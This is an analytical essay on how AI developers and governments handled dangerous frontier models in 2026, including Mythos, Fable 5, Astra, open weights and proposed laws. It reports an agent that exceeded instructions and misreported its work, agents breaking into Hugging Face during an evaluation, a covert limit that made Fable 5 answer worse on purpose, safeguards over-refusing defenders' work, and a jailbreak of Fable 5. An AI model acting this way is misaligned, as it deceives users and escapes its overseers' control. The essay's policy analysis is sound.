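Anthropic gave up sales to the general public by withholding Mythos, but nobody has published a good estimate of what those sales would have been worth. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who admired the move. But the free use and donations that Anthropic offered came to less than 1% of its revenue that quarter, and free use costs a company less than its list price. If Anthropic lacked the computers to serve such an expensive model to everyone, withholding it may have cost the company very little.

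OpenAI's sacrifices are easier to see. It paused some training, delayed Astra and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving the model had little value as publicity, since the news came from a newspaper and OpenAI published no test results. It also happened just as the company was hurrying to sign up investors before Anthropic's share sale. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.

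Delays will probably cost Anthropic more in the future. It has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity, with about $70 billion due within a year, and it will owe that money whether or not its latest model is on sale. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe, and not to bend to business pressure. Keeping that promise could be very expensive. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, an early sign that it may keep the promise.

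### How much withholding a model proves

Withholding a model is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be unlikely to do it. In an example with invented numbers, a sincere company believes its own warning, while an insincere one would issue the warning whether or not it believed it. Before the company acts, an observer gives it a 50% chance of being sincere.

If withholding is costly, suppose 60% of sincere companies would do it but only 10% of insincere ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a company that withholds its model is sincere:

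(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

Suppose companies lose little by withholding, and that 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would do it. By the same calculation, seeing a company withhold would raise the observer's probability that it is sincere from 0.50 to only 0.60.

Suppose independent testers now examine the models and confirm the claimed danger for 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones, regardless of how much a company loses by withholding its model.

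| Chance that the company is sincere (invented numbers) | Withholding is costly | Withholding is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Before it acts | 50% | 50% |
| After it withholds the model | 86% | 60% |
| After a tester also confirms the danger | 92% | 75% |
| After a tester instead fails to confirm it | 67% | 33% |

The test matters more when a company gives up little by withholding, because the observer has learned less from its behaviour. But the test helps only if insincere companies are wrong about the danger more often than sincere ones, as the example assumes. Someone who thinks the danger is real and the company is exploiting it would expect both kinds of company to pass, and so would learn nothing about sincerity from the result. Failing doesn't prove dishonesty either, since a sincere company can be mistaken.

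Real companies have mixed motives, and nobody knows the true percentages. Still, the example suggests that people arguing about Anthropic's sincerity should focus less on how alarming its announcement was and more on how much withholding Mythos cost the company. The public evidence doesn't show whether that cost was large or small, so the decision is only modest evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, despite the commercial reasons for it.

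### Sincerity, accuracy and profit

A warning can be sincere, accurate and profitable at once, so evidence on one of these questions may not help with the others. The best public evidence of sincerity is what a company gives up and whether its staff say the same things in private. The employees who told Axios in November that they feared their own companies' models had little reason to help market them. Internal records of why executives withheld a model would be stronger evidence.

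Researchers can judge whether the warnings are accurate from false-positive rates, comparisons with older tools, and outside tests against well-defended systems. Anthropic's share price and Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether Mythos can break into a browser. To measure commercial benefit, researchers would need sales records or surveys showing that customers would not have come without a warning. The draft bill is narrower evidence of which rules Anthropic will accept. It suggests that the company wanted protection from the government more than it wanted to burden its rivals.

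## The case that restricted access does more harm than good

Opponents of restricted access make two different demands. Banks, public bodies and security teams that were not among the first users of Mythos mostly want Anthropic to give them access. The model would stay on computers that Anthropic controls, so the company could still monitor these users and revoke their access. Open-weight advocates want developers to publish the parameters of powerful models so that nobody needs permission to use them. Both groups fear that attackers will get these capabilities anyway while most defenders wait. But a good argument for giving more organizations access does not always justify publishing the parameters.

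### Banks and public bodies without Mythos

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners of Project Glasswing. Other large American banks soon gained access. S&P Global reports that executives at Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon confirmed they had it, while euro-area banks still had none on 8 May.

European banks had expected access to Mythos sooner. On 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said British financial institutions would get the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Five days later Reuters published *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). But in July the head of one of Britain's largest banks said the big British lenders still had no date for access. Seers' *UK banks' lack of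 Mythos access a wake-up call* reports that only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, most of them the British operations of American lenders.

Anthropic was only partly responsible for European banks' lack of access to Mythos. It left them off its launch list but then tried to add about 70 organisations, and the White House spent weeks blocking the plan, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. The administration worried about misuse and doubted that there was enough secure infrastructure for a larger group. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, and the US Treasury had asked for it.

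The Next Web also reported in early May that no European government had access, although the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access, arguing that banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had Mythos. According to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026), Anthropic agreed to brief Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. A briefing can help officials plan, but banks can't use it to find the flaws in their own programs.

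At least one regulator, Switzerland's FINMA, warned that immediate, broad access to the model could itself endanger Swiss banks, because the findings might overwhelm the staff who have to deal with them. This is a good reason to give banks access gradually, but it doesn't justify starting with American banks.

The effect on open-source maintainers is harder to trace. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and repairs to open-source software reach users everywhere. Mozilla, for instance, patched 271 flaws in Firefox after one pass with Mythos, so a bank in Frankfurt got a safer browser without having access to the model. But the public list of partners doesn't show how many maintainers in other countries could use Mythos, and someone still has to search the bank's in-house software for flaws.

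Anthropic did widen access, expanding Glasswing to about 200 organisations in June. By mid-July it had begun giving Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to organisations outside the United States. Nine British banks that had been left out, including HSBC and Lloyds, planned to use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber instead, according to The Executive Brief's *UK banks pivot to OpenAI after Anthropic snubs them from Mythos access*. If that is right, the banks could still use a capable model, though not the best-known one.

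Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive who advises the British government on AI in banking, told Seers that Britain should build its own models and form relationships with AI companies in countries such as China and France. If other countries follow that advice, American restrictions will send some customers to developers that the US government can't supervise.

### A defender blocked by safeguards

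Safeguards can stop defenders from using a model even when anyone can buy access to it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. This meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the commercial models it tried first refused. Their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours where such work usually takes days, and it sent no credentials outside Hugging Face.

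Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open source was the fastest way to reach everyone, "not just the biggest companies". David Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Forlini (2026) quotes both men in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

Delangue's company depends on open models, so the lesson served his interests. But the company was more careful in its disclosure than either man was. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack.

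OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. This also counts against Sacks's conclusion, because the kind of protection that hindered the defender might have stopped the attacker. Approving incident responders in advance would keep most of that protection, although a small company may not think to apply for approval until it has been hacked.

### The argument for open weights

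Much of the technology industry made the case for open models in a letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Anthropic did not sign. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were reportedly considering restrictions.

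The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that many teams examining an open model will find and fix more of its faults. It warns that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also argues that a start-up or university can adapt an open model to its own needs without paying top prices or being locked in to one supplier.

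In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, many of whom would profit from more open models. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) explains that Nvidia has an interest in more open models because if a few customers came to dominate AI, they might design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's.

The list of signatories is also weak evidence that the industry opposes restricting a model like Mythos. Eight of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners signed, including Microsoft and Google. OpenAI also signed, and six weeks later it restricted Astra's advanced cyber functions. These companies evidently thought they could support open models in general and still limit access to the most dangerous models.

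Some advocates care less about cost than about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* focuses more on the state and argues that a variety of open models would make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information.

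Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, applied the argument to Mythos in an April Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He thought it untenable for the world to depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. But he admitted that hacking might be a "red line", beyond which publishing a model's parameters becomes morally grey. He also welcomed the delay, which he estimated at 6 to 18 months, before open models match closed ones' capabilities.

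Lambert expected running costs to limit misuse. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos might need around 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, but stressed that this was only an estimate. That cost would stop teenagers from running the model, but also small hospitals and volunteer maintainers, while a criminal gang hoping for a large ransom could pay it. At that price, open weights would help small defenders much less than the letter suggests.

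### Fable 5 and the hidden limit

The fear that AI laboratories are accumulating power seemed much less abstract after 9 June, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Approved partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which had added safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. They passed these requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions involved no such switch. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), one of the company's product heads conceded that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first.

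The 319-page system card also described a different kind of limit. If someone asked for help building a cutting-edge language model, for example with the systems that spread training across many computers, Fable 5 would give a worse answer than it could, without the user knowing. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

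Anthropic's stated reason was that its models might speed up other developers with weaker safeguards. Willison (2026) called this justification "pretty science-fiction".

Anthropic had disclosed the policy deep in a long document, but it concealed when the policy applied. An AI researcher whose code ran badly could not tell whether the idea was poor or the policy had limited the model's help, so the policy left many more people in doubt than the 0.03% suggests.

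The backlash began within hours. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had admired the decision to withhold Mythos, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken the model's help without telling the user. Ball also said that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Not everyone was angry. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote instead about how far Fable 5 outperformed other public models.

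Anthropic gave way the next day and apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It said it would now send flagged requests about AI development to Opus 4.8 and tell the user each time. In its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one could be narrower, with very few false positives. It warned that the change might block more harmless requests for a while.

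#### What the reversal settled

Anthropic stopped hiding the limit but kept it, which satisfied only some critics. Lambert had mainly objected to the concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, and asked why it had not treated AI research the same way. After Anthropic made the AI research limit visible too, he praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

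Other critics objected to the limit itself. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it. *Behold Mythos!* compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing programs. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limit would hinder people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Jeremy Howard, who had been undecided about GPT-2 in 2019, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research. He argued that if the company really wanted to slow AI down, it should stop using the model for that research and give it to everyone else. He said the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That doesn't follow, because a close rival could use the model to build a better one. But Howard was right that Anthropic treated itself differently, since it restricted others in the name of slowing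 AI development and announced no matching limit on itself.

The concealment is hard to defend even for people who favour restricted access, because a developer that asks the public to trust its warnings risks losing that trust if it is caught misleading its customers. The limit itself is more debatable. Anthropic had raised the same concern in a risk report in February, so it didn't invent the reason just for the launch. But the new safeguard also enforced a commercial rule, since Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

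### Complaints about Astra's rollout

OpenAI's staged release of Astra in September annoyed a different group, with many ChatGPT subscribers unhappy to be paying for a service whose newest model went first to organisations in the company's Daybreak security programme. Within hours Sam Altman apologised for the "messy rollout" and said he was working to get Astra to everyone as quickly as possible, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

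Altman apologized for delay and confusion, whereas Anthropic apologized, in similar terms, for deciding to hide something. OpenAI had told its subscribers they would have to wait, and they could see they did not yet have Astra. A short, announced delay does them little harm. It may do more harm to security teams outside Daybreak, though the complaints reported in the press came mainly from subscribers.

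Independent reviewers also had to wait. Simon Willison covered the launch using other people's test results and promised to write more once he had access. Testers of Fable 5 had access but could not always be sure which model was answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer. Testers who overlooked the log could credit Fable 5 with the weaker model's work. Such problems make it harder to check a developer's claims, including those about danger that justify the restrictions.

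### Replies from supporters of restriction

Supporters of restricted access say that the list of organisations with access can grow, as Glasswing's did. Starting cautiously also had some justification, since unauthorised users got into Mythos soon after its limited launch, and access can leak from every organisation added. But adding defenders to the list helps them little if attackers already have something similar by then. British banks heard in April that access would come "next week", and in July they still had no date. A government can also stop a developer from extending the list.

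Developers can also loosen safeguards later, as they learn which requests are harmless. Anthropic changed the Fable 5 policy under pressure in about a day, but the AI researchers who complained had large audiences. A security team in the middle of an attack can't wait for a public outcry, and users can't ask for changes to a safeguard they don't know about.

The strongest reply is that developers cannot take back open weights. The July letter concedes that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Newsroom America notes that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. These are good reasons not to publish the weights of Mythos, but they don't justify refusing a bank supervised access, which Anthropic could end at any time.

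The reply is also weaker once someone else has published a comparable model, because withholding a model then does less to stop attackers. In late September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had published in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. If Anthropic is right, defenders need strong models more urgently.

In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the open letter but disputed the assumption that wider access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. The example applies less easily to software, where a maintainer can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Amodei wanted mandatory tests of both open and closed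 models to settle such questions before release.

In December DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models, adopted a policy that accepts part of his argument. According to Inc. Russia, the policy has three levels, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the best open ones after routine checks. A model that matches or beats the best open ones but trails the best closed ones needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model equals the best closed ones in any of these areas, DeepSeek must show an adequate margin of safety before publishing its parameters. If it can't, it may delay the release, remove some abilities or publish a different model.

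These levels depend on how a model compares with its competitors, not on a fixed amount of harm. That makes sense for judging how much danger one more release would add. But as other developers publish stronger models, the same hacking ability would move from the strictest level to the most lenient, even if the world's software were no safer.

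## The case for government decisions, and what governments have done

DeepSeek's ethics committee and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are both internal bodies. Under policies like theirs, the developer chooses the limit, picks the tests and interprets the results. Some people object even when the developer is honest and careful, because they think a government should decide.

### The argument for public control

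A developer collects the revenue from a dangerous model, but much of the damage could fall on people who never used it, such as patients at a hospital whose computers stop working after a cyberattack. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece Common Dreams published before Anthropic's share sale, attributes part of the problem to limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

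Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage (the numbers are invented). The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the profit. But the shareholders can lose at most the company's $100 billion value, so their expected loss is $1 billion, and the release looks worthwhile to them.

Governments often deal with dangerous industries by requiring insurance or compensation funds, which pay victims after an accident. The opinion piece argues that no fund could pay for a catastrophe, so governments have to act beforehand by licensing developers, testing their models and stopping work that is too dangerous.

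The argument is also about democracy. In a CBS interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune. Voters can't directly dismiss safety inspectors either, but they can vote out the politicians who appoint them, and companies can challenge inspectors' decisions in court.

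Voluntary promises don't solve this problem, because a company can withdraw them. Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

These are good reasons to distrust a developer's judgement of its own model, but they don't show that officials would judge better. That depends on what officials know and what the law allows them to do.

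### Mandatory testing with a power to block

Amodei has made the most detailed proposal, in two essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, he described political institutions as very slow. He wanted the government to treat advanced models like aircraft, and to block or reverse the release of any model that failed its safety tests, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026).

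The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could bring those dangers sooner. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he also asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei went further. He proposed five principles for a federal law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in full:

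1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers with a government licence, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could stop its release, training or internal use.
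3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

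In June, Amodei had mainly asked for government control over releases. That power alone would not have let officials stop the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation. The November plan would also cover internal evaluations.

Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules.

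The waiting period is meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which each model builds a better successor with no human involvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six such generations a year, even if training took no time. But it would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, and a developer could keep using older models to work on the next one during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, called the waits "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration (Common Dreams, 2026).

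#### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic had already moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. It had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was transferring more than 100 others. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

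Anthropic also planned to test a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. He has a reason to accept a shorter wait for now, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. Still, 14 days is very little time to study a new model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

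#### Objections from people who want regulation

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported most of the plan but doubted it would have much force. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he pointed out that the large laboratories already test their models, and that a company could meet the rules with a risk assessment that revealed little. He also thought outside evaluators had not received the full employee-like access the companies had promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

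Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. They argued that case-by-case approval could therefore let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a government test would have the same weakness as a company's own, and the public might trust the government's test more.

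Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for what it proposed. The only federal bill he had seen the company support was its own leaked draft, which would have limited the government to blocking imminent catastrophes. To settle the matter, he proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei described and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports that bill.

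### Limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argued that people might not be able to control an AI they could not understand, even if it shared human aims perfectly. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

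Altman and Brockman also wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor their models.

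They called the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence one "that society must answer", but gave governments no particular role in answering it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they also didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. Perplexity is a difficult basis for such an agreement because, as Pachocki had acknowledged, it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step.

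OpenAI's essay is therefore mostly a proposal for an agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. But OpenAI has not rejected government testing. In June it proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised that plan for listing obligations without the steps that must come first, such as finding qualified people to run severe-risk evaluations.

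Altman and Brockman explained well why companies want common rules. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were being as careful. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. It is hard to say what would break that promise without a test for when control is at risk.

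### A ban

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to take the choice away from developers. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the federal government had comprehensive rules in place. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote on the day of Amodei's essay.

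A ban avoids some of the weaknesses in the other plans, because officials would not have to judge each model's safety and companies could not gain by passing an easy test. But it needs a workable definition of superintelligence, which is hard to write because today's models outdo most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The temporary pause could begin before anyone had agreed on a definition.

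Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and thinks developers can build it safely. Sanders replied that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, he disagrees with Sanders mainly about what other countries would do. If he wouldn't, they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much good it can do.

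### Capture and arbitrary power

Opponents of all these plans expect the government to use its power badly. David Sacks, President Trump's technology adviser, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), another critic accused Amodei of wanting rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply, shutting out start-ups and open models. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense".

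An industry can capture its regulator without corruption. A test may cost a small company as much as a large one, and the companies with the best models often know the most about how to test them. Governments and companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting California's AI law into practice, for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. By the time it appeared, one of them worked for California's emergency services office and another had joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had helped advise the group and had since joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they may also make officials reluctant to offend a future employer.

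A government may also use its power to punish companies it dislikes. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An administration willing to do that could refuse to approve a company's model and claim that safety was the reason. Amodei's limits on which risks count would make this harder, but officials would still have to judge how much risk was acceptable.

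### What governments did in 2026

Officials made many statements about dangerous models in 2026, but only a few of their acts required a developer to do anything.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Financial officials sought access to Mythos or information about it | Requests, warnings and a briefing |
| Early June | President Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity | Voluntary for developers |
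| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding until 30 June |
| July | Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | A proposal |
| August | The European Union gained new powers over AI models | Binding |
| September | Sanders and Casar introduced their ban | A proposal |
| 29 September | Six companies signed an accord at the White House | A voluntary promise |

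#### The financial authorities and Mythos

Financial officials responded to Mythos within weeks because banks run some of the software that a model like it could attack. Some asked for access to the model, the Swiss regulator warned against granting access too quickly, and Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board.

None of this bound Anthropic. Bank supervisors can tell a bank to repair its systems, but they don't supervise AI developers, so they had to ask for access. The Financial Stability Board has even less direct power, since it makes recommendations that national authorities need not follow. The White House had more influence, and held up Anthropic's plan to add more organisations.

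Trump's executive order in early June asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their models, but didn't require them to get approval for a release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend every foreign national's access to that model and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Two days earlier, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to reverse dangerous releases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no details. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's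 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

#### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Once a product is controlled, a company needs a licence to provide it to a foreign national abroad. The law firm Steptoe explains that the controls also apply inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports", under which giving a foreign national access in California counts as an export to that person's home country.

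Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking other countries. It would have had to work out which people in the United States were foreign nationals, including its own employees, and get licences for them or keep them out. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that an internal tool or an autonomous agent might send requests to the model on a foreign employee's behalf. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers the same day but kept its other models available.

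Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export-control law was poorly suited to the purpose. If the danger was that criminals could use Fable 5 to break into computers, American criminals were as dangerous as foreign ones. The order protected against both only because Anthropic found it impractical to separate American users from foreign ones.

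#### What the government had seen

Amazon, which sold access to Claude through its cloud service, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Amazon's researchers had obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Steptoe, citing Axios, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials.

Anthropic described the finding as much less serious. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it, which is also ordinary work for defenders. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any trick.

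Anthropic distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help in specific circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Before launch, testers including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought that no developer could achieve perfect protection, and that a government recall of every model with a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

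That objection is strong if Anthropic described the finding correctly. An official might still have worried that one way around the safeguards would lead to others, since the underlying unrestricted model was Mythos 5. The government published no finding, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Some experts had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's own claims in April, although the company had at least published several detailed examples.

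Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

#### The reaction to the order

The order had supporters in both parties. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sided with the administration and said it was "very concerning" how far the models could get into government and banking systems. Many security specialists opposed the order. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, called the controls on foreigners inside the country "just absurd". In an open letter, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

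The immediate problem for businesses was that a product they relied on had disappeared without warning. Two law firms gave advice that applies whether or not the model was dangerous. Steptoe advised companies not to rely on a single model for critical work, and noted that global companies might have to decide which staff could use a tool based on their citizenship. Greenberg Traurig told companies to find every system that could call Fable 5 and to record when they cut off access.

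#### The terms of its return

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to selected government organisations again. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for testing models' security. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July, and customers of the big cloud companies got it back soon after.

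In return, Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness Amazon had found. These sent more cybersecurity questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that the model had become worse, and that it refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. Other customers were angry about the price, because Anthropic planned to let subscribers spend only half their usage credits on Fable 5. Anthropic then extended their full access until 12 July.

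The government thus obtained stricter safeguards from Anthropic and a role in future testing, without Congress passing a law on either. DeepLearning.AI reports that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July, weeks after an executive order had described such access as voluntary.

People who favour public control can point out that officials acted within days of the launch and got changes to the product. But the episode also supports those who fear arbitrary power, because no developer could have known in advance what standard it had to meet. DeepLearning.AI, which doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, asked that they at least use a predictable process. It also warned that other countries would now have a stronger reason to build their own models or buy them elsewhere.

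### After the summer's incidents

Congress had begun to respond to the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI warned about Astra. In July, members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. On 6 August, the day before OpenAI's warning, Representative Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass it that year. He said advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which his office posted.

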